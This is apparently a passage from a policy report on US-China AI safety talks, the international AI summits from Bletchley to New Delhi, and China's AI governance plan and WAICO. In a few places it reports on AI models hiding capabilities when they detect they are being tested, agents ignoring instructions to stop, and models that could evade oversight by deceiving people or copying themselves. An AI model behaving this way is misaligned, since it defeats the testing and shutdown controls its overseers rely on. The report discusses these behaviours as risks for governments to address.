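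But the premise doesn't cover what each government fears from the other's deliberate use of AI. Bessent feared losing the AI race because he feared Chinese weapons, and cooperation against criminals does nothing about those. In the May talks, he left this fear aside and proposed a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". Fudan University's analysts read this as a deliberate move towards a threat both sides could agree on. They are probably right, and the move shows how much of the problem the two governments have to set aside to find a danger they share.

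### Whether both sides see the same danger

A government can regard AI as a tool and still take loss of control seriously. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known defenders of the tool view. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compared AI to electricity and the internet and objected to treating it as a separate, superintelligent species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect the speed of AI's effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. Yet they call advanced AI transformative and want evidence on whether it can improve itself. They favour a broad range of defences, not just alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). They think the most neglected defence is resilience, or society's ability to withstand failures and misuse.

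Researchers who worry far more about losing control make the same recommendation. In 2026 Casper and colleagues added societal resilience to their research agenda as a fourth pillar, alongside risk assessment, safe development and control, because recent incidents had shown that prevention alone was failing. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, had proposed incompletely theorised agreements so that scholars concerned with AI's immediate harms and those concerned with its long-term dangers could support the same policies. But most resilience work is domestic. A country can patch its hospitals' software without consulting any other, so two governments may agree that resilience matters and still see little need for a treaty. The main exception is shared reporting of serious incidents.

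A productivity-minded government has a more direct reason to care about control, because doubts about the reliability and security of AI agents are slowing their adoption. Casper and colleagues describe progress on these problems as both a help to innovation and a safeguard. China is unlikely to meet its adoption targets with agents that ignore instructions to stop. One Chinese official statement calls for "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments", as quoted in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The institute campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, so it collected the most encouraging quotations, but even a planner who cares only about output could endorse this one.

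People who hold the two visions disagree about how bad a loss of control could be. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool imagines a damaged factory or a ruined database, while someone who expects superintelligence may imagine the end of human rule. That is why, in the hypothetical negotiation, a training limit offers so little to the state that wants AI for productivity.

Shared vocabulary can conceal this difference. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, and it appears in the joint statements that Chinese and Western scientists draft at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The English text of their 2024 Venice statement calls AI safety a global public good. The Chinese text uses 人工智能安全, which an official in the security ministry could equally read as "AI security", including protection from hackers and subversive content. The ambiguity does not harm the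 signatories, who are mostly computer scientists and know what they mean. Their 2025 statement is harder to misread because its Chinese title names alignment (对齐) and human control.

But "control" is also ambiguous. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments on Xi Jinping's speech of July 2026, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out that "controllability" in Chinese policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Arcesati saw something new in Xi's explicit use of "loss of control" (失控), the first known time he had applied the term specifically to AI, but doubted that China's leaders meant the same thing by it as the international AI safety community. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group offered a different explanation for the change, saying that officials treated the dangers of the most advanced systems as remote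 while Chinese models lagged, and became more attentive as those models approached the frontier. If Lu is right, recognition of the danger depends partly on a country's position in the race, and it could grow without any change in what Beijing thinks AI is for.

Governments can also recognise a hazard without giving it priority. The organisers of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance received more than 1,500 written submissions before the event in July 2026. According to Brookings, governments were the only group to put capacity building first, which means helping poorer countries acquire computing power, skills and AI services. Most other groups put safety first. Many governments could therefore sincerely accept the second premise and still direct their diplomatic effort to other issues.

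### What rivals could share

The third premise has received the most detailed study. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines four kinds of safety work for four risks: that joint work might advance dangerous AI everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

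| Area | Example | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about a site's hardware and security; a hidden backdoor lets a cheat fake compliance |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | States steer standards to suit themselves |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner tampers with it or uses it to build dangerous systems |
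| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can mount a cyberattack | Test methods improve the rival's models; tests reveal national weaknesses |

Bucknall and colleagues judged verification methods and protocols the easier areas for cooperation. Protocols mostly record common knowledge, so sharing them reveals little. Verification research can stay within claims both sides have already made, as under the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory using only certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Evaluations are harder because an accurate test of a dangerous ability has to draw out the model's best performance. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. Sharing a technique like that to make tests more reliable also gives others a way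 to make models more capable.

This is a technical version of the missing R. It also casts doubt on a claim by Casper and colleagues, who cite the study to support their view that safety research is often in everyone's interest. They claim that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn serves every party "at little to no competitive cost". That is fair for a definition of an incident. But their priorities also include harder tests of AI's offensive cyber abilities and experiments that measure how much a model helps someone trying to make a weapon, and Bucknall and colleagues would class much of that work as sensitive.

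The analysis covers security between rivals but not visions of AI's purpose. A state that wants AI sovereignty might rank the four areas differently. Washington and Beijing see almost no downside to protocols because they expect to write them. A country that expects to receive protocols written by others sees them as foreign rules, but it would welcome a share in a computing cluster.

American and Chinese researchers already share a good deal. They write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and since 2017 China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, though most of those papers have no foreign author. Scientists evidently find topics they can work on together without giving away anything vital. It's less clear that they would still be free to do so if their governments began to treat safety research as strategic.

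### How much each side needs to see

Some agreements require compliance to be more visible than others do. An incident channel requires very little visibility, because the victim of a large cyberattack usually notices the attack even if the other side doesn't report it. Even so, Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, list mistrust among the obstacles to the notification system the two governments discussed that September.

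A training limit needs far more. In 2025 Bucknall and colleagues wrote that methods for verifying the use of computing power were at an early stage, and that formal proofs that a system meets its specification were inadequate for language models. Some models can also tell when they are being tested and may hide what they can do, which Casper and colleagues report is now a major practical challenge for safety testing. Developers also increasingly use AI to oversee AI. Even an honest government might therefore be unable to assure its rival that a model lacked some dangerous ability, because its own experts wouldn't know. The fourth premise was still false for binding limits in 2026.

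### What scientists from rival countries have signed

American and Chinese scientists have repeatedly agreed on texts, which one would not expect if agreement required a common purpose. In addition to the IDAIS meetings, some from both countries signed the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Its 2025 predecessor involved a similar number of experts from 11 countries, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*.

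| Statement | Signatories or contributors include | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, near Oxford, October 2023 | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| IDAIS, Beijing, March 2024 | The same four; Geoffrey Hinton; the chief executive of Zhipu AI | A ban on AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its makers, or enable cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction |
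| IDAIS, Venice, September 2024 | Yao, Bengio, Russell, Hinton; former Irish president Mary Robinson | Emergency preparedness agreements; proof of safety from developers; research on verification |
| IDAIS, Shanghai, July 2025 | Yao, Zhang, Bengio, Russell, Hinton; an Anthropic researcher | Mandatory safety tests; verifiable global red lines with an international body; systems that are safe by design |
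| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Yao, Bengio, Hinton; many public figures | No superintelligence before broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable, and strong public support |
| Singapore Consensus, July 2026 | Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance | Research priorities in risk assessment, development, control and resilience |

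These texts are specific. The Beijing red lines name particular abilities, and the Venice statement would have developers demonstrate to their own national authorities that they won't cross those lines (Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*). The role of national authorities matters for sovereignty, because a domestic regulator would do the checking that might otherwise fall to a foreign inspector.

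However, the record is narrower than the number of statements suggests. Yao, Bengio and Russell signed all four IDAIS texts and sat on the steering committee in Singapore. They and their colleagues signed as individuals, and they already believed the danger was real. Signing also doesn't reliably commit the signatories' own companies. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's founder and chief executive, signed the Beijing ban on AI that can improve itself autonomously, yet by 2026 Zhipu was reportedly aiming for a model that trains itself. The company could argue that its engineers approve each step, but the case shows how quickly a commercial aim can conflict with a scientific consensus.

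Governments have a larger role in the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that the countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned. For the 2026 edition, 29 nations (including China), the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated someone to the advisory panel, and over 100 experts contributed (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*). But the panel gave only technical feedback, and the full report endorses no policy. The report shows that officials from very different countries will accept a common description of the risks, which supports only the second premise.

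The Beijing meeting's effect on government is hard to trace. Its organisers say that senior Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" for the red lines, but organisers usually report enthusiasm. Better evidence comes from Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed China's Politburo on AI in April 2025. That July, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, Zheng warned publicly that AI which improves itself could lead to a loss of control. Xi himself used the phrase a year later. This order of events fits the hope of ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues that scientists can influence governments by first agreeing among themselves, but it fits Lu's explanation about better Chinese models equally well.

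The contributors listed for Singapore in 2026 include two people from a research academy under China's industry ministry, and staff from the British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes, but nobody from the US government. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which Segerie helped to promote, urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state backed it. By early December 2026 there was no such agreement, and neither the US nor China had adopted the prohibition on superintelligence.

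### The case for talks, and the reply that they help the rival

Singer turned the argument into a policy proposal on May 13, 2026, the day before Trump and Xi met in Beijing. The first official talks, in 2024, had failed because the American experts wanted to discuss extreme risks while the Chinese side hoped to loosen export controls. Singer thought talks could now go better because China was investing in safety. Shanghai AI Lab had run its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results resembled his company's.

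Singer wanted an agenda limited to extreme risks and rejected any deal that exchanged chips for safety commitments. This makes the proposal an unusually clean test of the shared-danger argument, because Beijing would have to join for the sake of safety alone.

Singer would begin with how to test models, though Bucknall and colleagues consider this one of the harder areas for cooperation. The proposal meets part of this objection by limiting what the two sides share. Neither side would explain how it prompts models to reveal sensitive data or share specialist knowledge in fields like biology, and American companies would advise on what to hold back. The two governments could still compare how they organise red teams, the groups that try to make a model misbehave before its release. Even so, discussing common definitions of incidents would be less risky and might be a better place to begin.

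Sceptics reply that dialogue helps the rival, by giving it either information or more time. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026), former US officials answer the first objection by arguing that talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This may persuade Americans, but it accepts the sceptics' assumption that dialogue should be judged by which side gains an advantage. The two governments can't both gain an advantage over the other, and an official in Beijing who reads this argument has a new reason to send a delegation that says nothing. A sounder answer is that both sides can learn something useful about accidents without changing the balance between them.

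Whether talks give a rival time to catch up depends on what the talks are for. A rival gains no time from an incident channel, but it can from negotiations over a training limit. The country that is behind can keep working while the leader hesitates, or can argue that the leader should postpone new export controls because of the talks. The sceptics have a strong case on such negotiations as long as verification is poor.

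Bessent justified talking by saying "we are in the lead". If Washington will talk only while it is ahead, its willingness depends on the race as well as the danger, and its lead is shrinking on some measures. Analysts at Fudan University cite a gap of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models on one popular ranking in March 2026. A leading country that sees its advantage shrinking may become more willing to accept mutual limits or may stop talking altogether, and we can't predict which from the shared danger alone.

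The summit in Washington that September ended without a formal AI agreement, though US officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, thought both sides wanted to avoid a catastrophe, but that their belief in AI's value for global competition made it "very difficult to take aggressive action together" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

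## Who signed what at the AI summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

The Trump–Xi meeting of September 2026 produced one result on AI, which is too little evidence to choose between theories. The international AI summits that began in 2023 allow more comparison, because many of the same governments attended while the declared purpose changed. Britain held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit in Seoul six months later and dropped "safety" from the name. France held an AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and India held an AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

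The main texts were all joint statements that required little of the governments that signed them. They can show whether governments with different visions of AI's purpose will sign such a statement, but not whether they would accept a limit.

| Text | Declared purpose | US | China | UK | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Safe development of the most advanced AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
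| Bletchley statement on safety testing | Governments and companies working together on tests | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | The same, with more detail on severe risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | "Inclusive and sustainable" AI | No | Yes | No | Yes |
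| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Spreading AI's benefits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain convened the first summit to "identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models (UK government, *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park*, 2023). Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They agreed that such models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or because people failed to control them, and were especially concerned about the risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

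The commitments in the Bletchley Declaration were milder than its warnings. Its signatories resolved to identify risks of shared concern, build a common scientific understanding of them, and support an international network of research on frontier safety. Each would write its own policies, which they recognised "may differ based on national circumstances". None took on a duty to test models or report accidents. The declaration also gave governments with different visions of AI's purpose reasons other than safety to sign, including clean energy and public services, regulation that favours innovation, and capacity building for poorer countries.

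At the same meeting, a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and ten technology companies went further. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they backed cooperation between governments and developers on testing AI models. Neither China nor India took part. The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) came from the same ten countries and the EU. They attached a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and called for cooperation to "protect and promote democratic values", according to the copy on the Canadian Prime Minister's website. China would have had trouble signing a text with that phrase, whatever its views on AI.

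Two documents issued six months apart have identical backers, so the hosts probably picked the group first and settled the wording afterwards. That is a likelier reason for China's and India's absence than the texts becoming more demanding. India also signed a statement that was more specific about danger than the Bletchley text. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued it on the second day in Seoul, and it covered models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves.

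China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign the statement, which is better evidence that Beijing holds back when commitments become more specific. The Chinese company Zhipu, however, joined 15 other developers in Seoul in promising to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks below thresholds they had set.

### Two refusals in Paris

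France's aims for its summit went beyond safety. The Center for Strategic and International Studies judges in *France's AI Action Summit* that the French approach made consensus much harder to reach but helped the country attract investment. France announced more than €109 billion in investment. The signatories' priorities included access to AI for poorer countries, good jobs, environmental sustainability and avoiding market concentration. They launched a platform for public-interest AI and welcomed an observatory, with the International Energy Agency, to track AI's energy use.

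The 2025 Paris summit statement had one short paragraph on safety. In it, the governments praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity", roughly the reliability of what people read and see. They did not mention biological weapons or loss of control over AI. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 60 signatories, including China, India, the EU and the African Union Commission, while CSIS counts 61. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign.

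Neither government immediately explained itself, the Deccan Herald reported, so the best guide to American motives is the speech that Vice President JD Vance gave at the summit. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), Vance had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, and thought that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He gave several reasons for distrusting regulation:

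- It could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".
- Large companies often ask for safety rules because the rules protect them from smaller competitors.
- European laws on online content and privacy already burden American companies, and Washington would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" further.
- Governments and companies had used AI to push social agendas, and the administration wanted American AI free of ideological bias.

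Vance also warned against partnerships with authoritarian regimes, which he accused of stealing AI and using it for surveillance and propaganda. Rivalry with China may have played some part in the US refusal to sign, since China's representatives were about to sign the same text. But Vance spent more of the speech on European regulators than on China.

He still asked for "international regulatory regimes" that would help the technology grow instead of strangling it. Washington seems to have disliked the language of this particular text. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* mentions reports that the Americans had raised concerns about the wording, which was said to include "sustainable and inclusive AI". Timing made a compromise harder, because Trump had been back in office for three weeks. Worldcrunch pointed out that diplomats usually work on such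 documents for weeks, and that this was the first international one drafted since his return.

The two sides in Paris disagreed about regulation and about which social goals belonged in a statement on AI, but hardly about what AI is for. Vance predicted that AI would make people "more productive, more prosperous and more free" and would supplement workers instead of replacing them. The Paris signatories also wanted AI to raise productivity and improve working conditions. That week, both sides described AI as a way to raise productivity, yet they couldn't agree on a text with no binding commitments.

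Britain refused for nearly the opposite reason. The prime minister's office complained that the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided "harder questions" about national security, and added, "This isn't about the US", according to LBC. Ministers kept to this account. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament in March, Clark (2025) said that Britain agreed with much of the text and had worked hard on it with the French, but that the negotiators could not agree on every part. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July, Twycross (2025) repeated the two objections from the prime minister's office. Britain did sign separate Paris agreements on sustainability, cybersecurity and AI's effect on the workforce, so it evidently did not object to the word "sustainable".

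The documents partly support the security complaint. The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), in the version published by Digital Watch, opens with a note limiting it to civil uses of AI. That limit alone can't explain Britain's refusal to sign, because according to the note earlier summits had followed the same practice, and Britain had signed their texts. But the French text also dropped cyberattacks and biological misuse, two dangers of civilian AI that Britain had put into the Bletchley text. Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

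Many British commentators thought Britain's real motive was to please Trump and avoid tariffs. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* calls that explanation convenient and looks for domestic causes, since the government was also putting off its own AI bill indefinitely. A government that wanted stronger global rules would presumably have moved faster on national ones. Britain's stated reasons were probably sincere, but they don't seem enough to explain its break with France, Japan, Canada and the EU.

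### How the United States signed in New Delhi

A year later Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, led the American delegation to India. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he told the other governments, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He wanted rules to be local and suited to particular uses. He accused international forums, including the UN's dialogue on AI, of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear". He welcomed the summits' move from safety to action to impact, though he suspected the new names were mostly cosmetic.

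He gave the speech on Friday, February 20, before the summit's declaration came out, according to Daily Tribune's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026). On Saturday the United States endorsed the declaration, as did China. By February 21, 88 countries and organisations had endorsed it, and Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91 three days later, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The final list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 entries, namely 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The countries include Britain, Russia, Iran and India.

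EU officials had circulated a revised draft on February 10, ten days before Kratsios's speech, and the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) matches the final version almost word for word. The United States did not win a last-minute rewrite or change its mind overnight, and its delegation very likely knew what it would endorse when Kratsios spoke.

The two acts are compatible because Kratsios used "governance" to mean "bureaucracies and centralized control". The declaration creates neither, and it doesn't require governments to accept inspections, submit reports or pass laws. It contains the word "voluntary" ten times, and the preamble commits governments to cooperate "while respecting national sovereignty". The signatories mostly just "take note of" India's initiatives, such as a charter on access to AI resources and a network of scientific institutions. Diplomats use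 that phrase to acknowledge something without approving it.

Kratsios had also told governments not to join "purely symbolic" efforts, but that phrase fairly describes what the United States endorsed the next day. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) noted that the statement contained no concrete commitments.

American commercial interests probably account for the exception. Kratsios came to the summit to sell American AI. He defined "real AI sovereignty" as owning and using the best technology, and called complete self-sufficiency unrealistic for any country. By this definition, a country could buy American chips and models and still consider itself sovereign. He announced government finance for poorer buyers, a programme to fit their own companies' products into American systems, and a branch of the Peace Corps to send technical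 volunteers. Brookings observed that the speech took account of how widely countries now want sovereign AI. Fortune (2026) reported that India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains meant to counter China, on the sidelines of the summit. It would have been odd for the United States to welcome India as a partner and refuse to sign its harmless summit declaration in the same week.

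Governments have little to gain or lose by signing a non-binding text like the one from New Delhi, so courtesy to the host can be enough to produce a signature, and dislike of a phrase can be enough to prevent one. The Paris statement wasn't binding either, but to sign it, a new American administration would have had to endorse "inclusive" and "sustainable" AI, gender equality, less market concentration and new UN bodies on AI. The New Delhi text contains none of these, nor the word "governance".

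### What best predicts a signature

A summit's declared purpose predicts very little about who signs its statement. All four governments signed in Bletchley, where the purpose was safety, and in New Delhi, where it was adoption. Different visions of AI did not prevent agreement on the Bletchley text, which brought together the American laboratories' home government, Chinese planners and countries that mainly wanted access to AI. The four split in Seoul and in Paris, but a clash of purposes explains neither case well. Safety was still a main aim in Seoul, and all four had endorsed that aim six months earlier. In Paris, the United States broke with governments whose stated hopes for AI were much like its own.

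The strength of the commitments explains somewhat better who signed. China signed none of the three texts that went beyond generalities on safety, though it may not have had the chance to sign two of them. But strength cannot explain why two governments refused to sign the Paris statement and later signed the New Delhi one, which required about as little.

A change of government fits the American refusal in Paris well but fails as a general explanation of who signed. Both governments that refused had taken office since Seoul, Labour in July 2024 and Trump's in January 2025, while China and India kept the same leaders throughout. It is hard to imagine Joe Biden's administration refusing the word "inclusive". But Indonesia and the Netherlands also had new governments by the time of Paris, and both signed there as they had at Bletchley. The same Trump and Labour governments also endorsed a declaration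 in New Delhi.

The explanation that best fits the record is that governments will all sign a text only if it binds nobody and avoids language that any of them is campaigning against at the time. A change of government matters because it changes which language is unwelcome. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on four governments and a handful of documents, and Britain fits it badly. Britain objected that the Paris text had too little on governance and national security, yet it endorsed the New Delhi text, which had nothing on governance and only one clause about "potential security aspects". Perhaps Britain had lowered its expectations, or perhaps it didn't want to stand apart once the United States had rejoined the signatories.

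### Whether safety was the price of a longer list

The Bletchley Declaration began with 29 signatories, the Paris statement had about 60, and the New Delhi one has 92. Critics say the hosts won this support by dropping the summits' original purpose. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *AI Action Summit*, reported that the Paris meeting had already sidelined discussion of AI's risks. The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the New Delhi text, and its section on "secure and trusted AI" relies on voluntary, industry-led measures and a shared library of technical tools. India also announced voluntary commitments by leading AI companies to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. These commitments are useful, but they would not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

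The critics are right that the text became vaguer, but their case that vaguer language attracted more signatories is weaker. Much of the growth comes from wider attendance, since Bletchley was small by design and more than 100 countries had participants in Paris. China and India had both signed a warning of catastrophic harm in 2023, so neither needed it removed. The United States probably did need it removed, since Kratsios attacked "risk-focused obsessions" and "speculative risks" in New Delhi and his delegation would have been unlikely to sign a second Bletchley text. On this reading, the summits gave up their safety content largely to get one country's signature, though that country has the most capable models.

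Defenders of the wider agenda point to the broader range of countries that attended. NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* credits India with opening the conversation to Latin America, Africa and beyond. It quotes Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, who thought it was good for the world that people not see AI only as a race between the US and China. The signatory lists also show wider participation, with three African countries endorsing the Bletchley Declaration and twelve endorsing New Delhi's, although Nigeria, which had signed at both Bletchley and Paris, is missing from the New Delhi list.

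Because these countries depend on models developed elsewhere, including them could eventually help with an incident channel or common testing standards. So far they have attended the summits but contributed nothing on safety, because the hosts didn't ask them to. A fair test of the wider agenda would be to offer the same 90 countries an agreement that combines access to computing power with a duty to report serious accidents, and see how many sign.

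### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on June 21 and 22, 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). The motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) lists the Swiss government's two priorities as using AI for innovation, well-being and social progress, and developing and using it reliably and responsibly. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, will lead the work as the government's delegate. The budget is about six million francs, and sponsors are to have no influence.

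La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported in July that Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister for the environment, transport and communications, wants developing countries to take part fully and AI governance to be "operational". That would be a change from New Delhi and may be difficult to achieve with a government that has said it totally rejects global governance. The Swiss plans do at least put trustworthy development on the same level as innovation.

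## China's Global AI Governance Action Plan and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Between 2023 and 2026, the hosts of the AI summits gradually shifted their focus from safety to development. China combined both in one programme from the start. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai and, as Carnegie (2026) recounts, proposed a world AI organisation. Twenty-nine countries founded it a year later. China's safety proposals therefore come with a development programme and a Chinese-led forum. Whether this makes a safety agreement harder to reach depends on how closely Beijing has linked the three.

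### Thirteen actions, one of them on safety

The English text of the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) sets out thirteen actions in about 1,500 words. Most concern the spread of AI. The plan calls on governments to build data centres and clean power, bring AI into factories, farms and hospitals, pool data, and support open-source software. It also calls for help for the Global South, roughly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. "AI Plus", the name of China's domestic AI adoption policy, appears as a goal for the world.

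Action 10 covers safety. It is the longest of the thirteen, though it takes up only about a tenth of the text. In it, the drafters call on governments to:

- assess AI's risks in good time and prepare responses, working towards a "widely recognized safety governance framework"
- sort AI systems into categories and tiers, so that each gets the management its risk requires
- build a system for testing and evaluating risks
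- share information about safety risks and threats, and develop an emergency response
- protect personal information and the data that developers use to train models
- invest in research and make AI easier to interpret
- explore ways of tracing how people use AI services, to prevent misuse.

The Global AI Governance Action Plan's proposals for sharing warnings and responding to emergencies could develop into an incident channel, and its proposal for a common evaluation system could lead to shared testing practices. But the plan commits nobody to either. It uses verbs such as "explore", "promote" and "advocate", sets no deadlines or thresholds, and doesn't specify who would run a test or receive a warning.

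The plan does not use the terms "superintelligence" or "loss of control". Its nearest equivalents are the principle of "controllability" and a mention of "unprecedented risks and challenges". It also omits biological weapons and cyberattacks. China had already endorsed much stronger language at Bletchley, so it could have accepted such language here. The drafters probably left it out because they were writing for governments whose main worry was being left without AI.

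The Global AI Governance Action Plan makes its most practical safety offer in action 12, on capacity building, where it encourages leading AI countries to set up "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". Under mutual recognition, one country accepts the results of another country's tests, so a developer doesn't have to repeat them. A government with no AI testers of its own could rely on a test done in Shanghai or London. Mutual recognition would also make it easier for Chinese companies to sell their models abroad.

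Such an arrangement is only as reliable as the weakest test it covers. Veronika Blablová, a researcher on Asia quoted in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), points to studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to jailbreak (that is, to get past their safeguards) than comparable Western ones. Countries that accepted lax tests would let in models with this weakness, while insisting on rigorous tests could give Chinese developers a commercial reason to fix it.

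### Sovereignty, barriers and open models

Respect for national sovereignty is one of the plan's principles. Action 11 repeats it, names the UN as the main channel for governance, and supports the UN's new scientific panel and dialogue on AI. Beijing has since developed the principle further, writing in a paper for UN talks on cybersecurity in July 2026 that all countries have the right to "independently choose their paths" in digital technology, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. Governments could share warnings and recognise each other's tests under that principle, but they could hardly use it to justify foreign inspections.

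The call in action 2 to "reduce and remove technology barriers" is harder for Washington to accept. American export controls on AI chips are the obvious barrier, though the plan doesn't name them. Xi came closer to naming them in July 2026, when he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, as quoted in *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (Li, 2026). A US administration that endorsed the whole plan would be criticising its own policy. Negotiators seeking a compromise could start with the milder wording in action 5, the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources", which would let Washington go on treating its best chips as sensitive.

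The plan's development aims also conflict with one of its safety aims. A company can trace misuse of a model that runs on its own servers, but it usually can't see what people do with a downloaded copy. The plan nevertheless calls for more open-source AI, and downloadable models are Chinese companies' main offering to the world. To address the risk, the plan proposes "technical safety guidelines for open-source communities", which would help careful developers but do little to stop criminals from misusing the models.

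Beijing may be reconsidering open models for its own reasons. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreign users should still be able to download their models. Restrictions would make some kinds of misuse easier to prevent, but would also remove much of what China offers developing countries.

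### Who joined the new organisation

Beijing spent a year gathering support for the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xi promoted the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2025, and officials were stepping up preparations by June 2026, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). On July 16, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement establishing WAICO, which is headquartered in Shanghai. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) notes that no country had formally announced before then that it would join.

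The founders include ten African and twelve Asian countries, as well as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela. The five founders from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, are Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar (Starr, 2026, *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group*). Four more are in Central Asia, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by the RCC, a regional communications body of post-Soviet states. Chatham House counts all 29 founders as Global South countries, a label that fits Russia, Belarus and Serbia poorly.

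Eight more governments signed on July 30 and 31: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). By mid-August WAICO had 38 members, and Beijing calls all of them founders.

The United States and India stayed out, although India's government wants much of what WAICO offers. At its own summit in February, India asked the world to spread AI's benefits, and China signed that declaration. So India probably didn't stay out because of a difference over AI's purpose. Its rivalry with China and its new membership in Pax Silica, the American-led chip alliance, are more likely reasons, although India may also prefer forums it helps to design.

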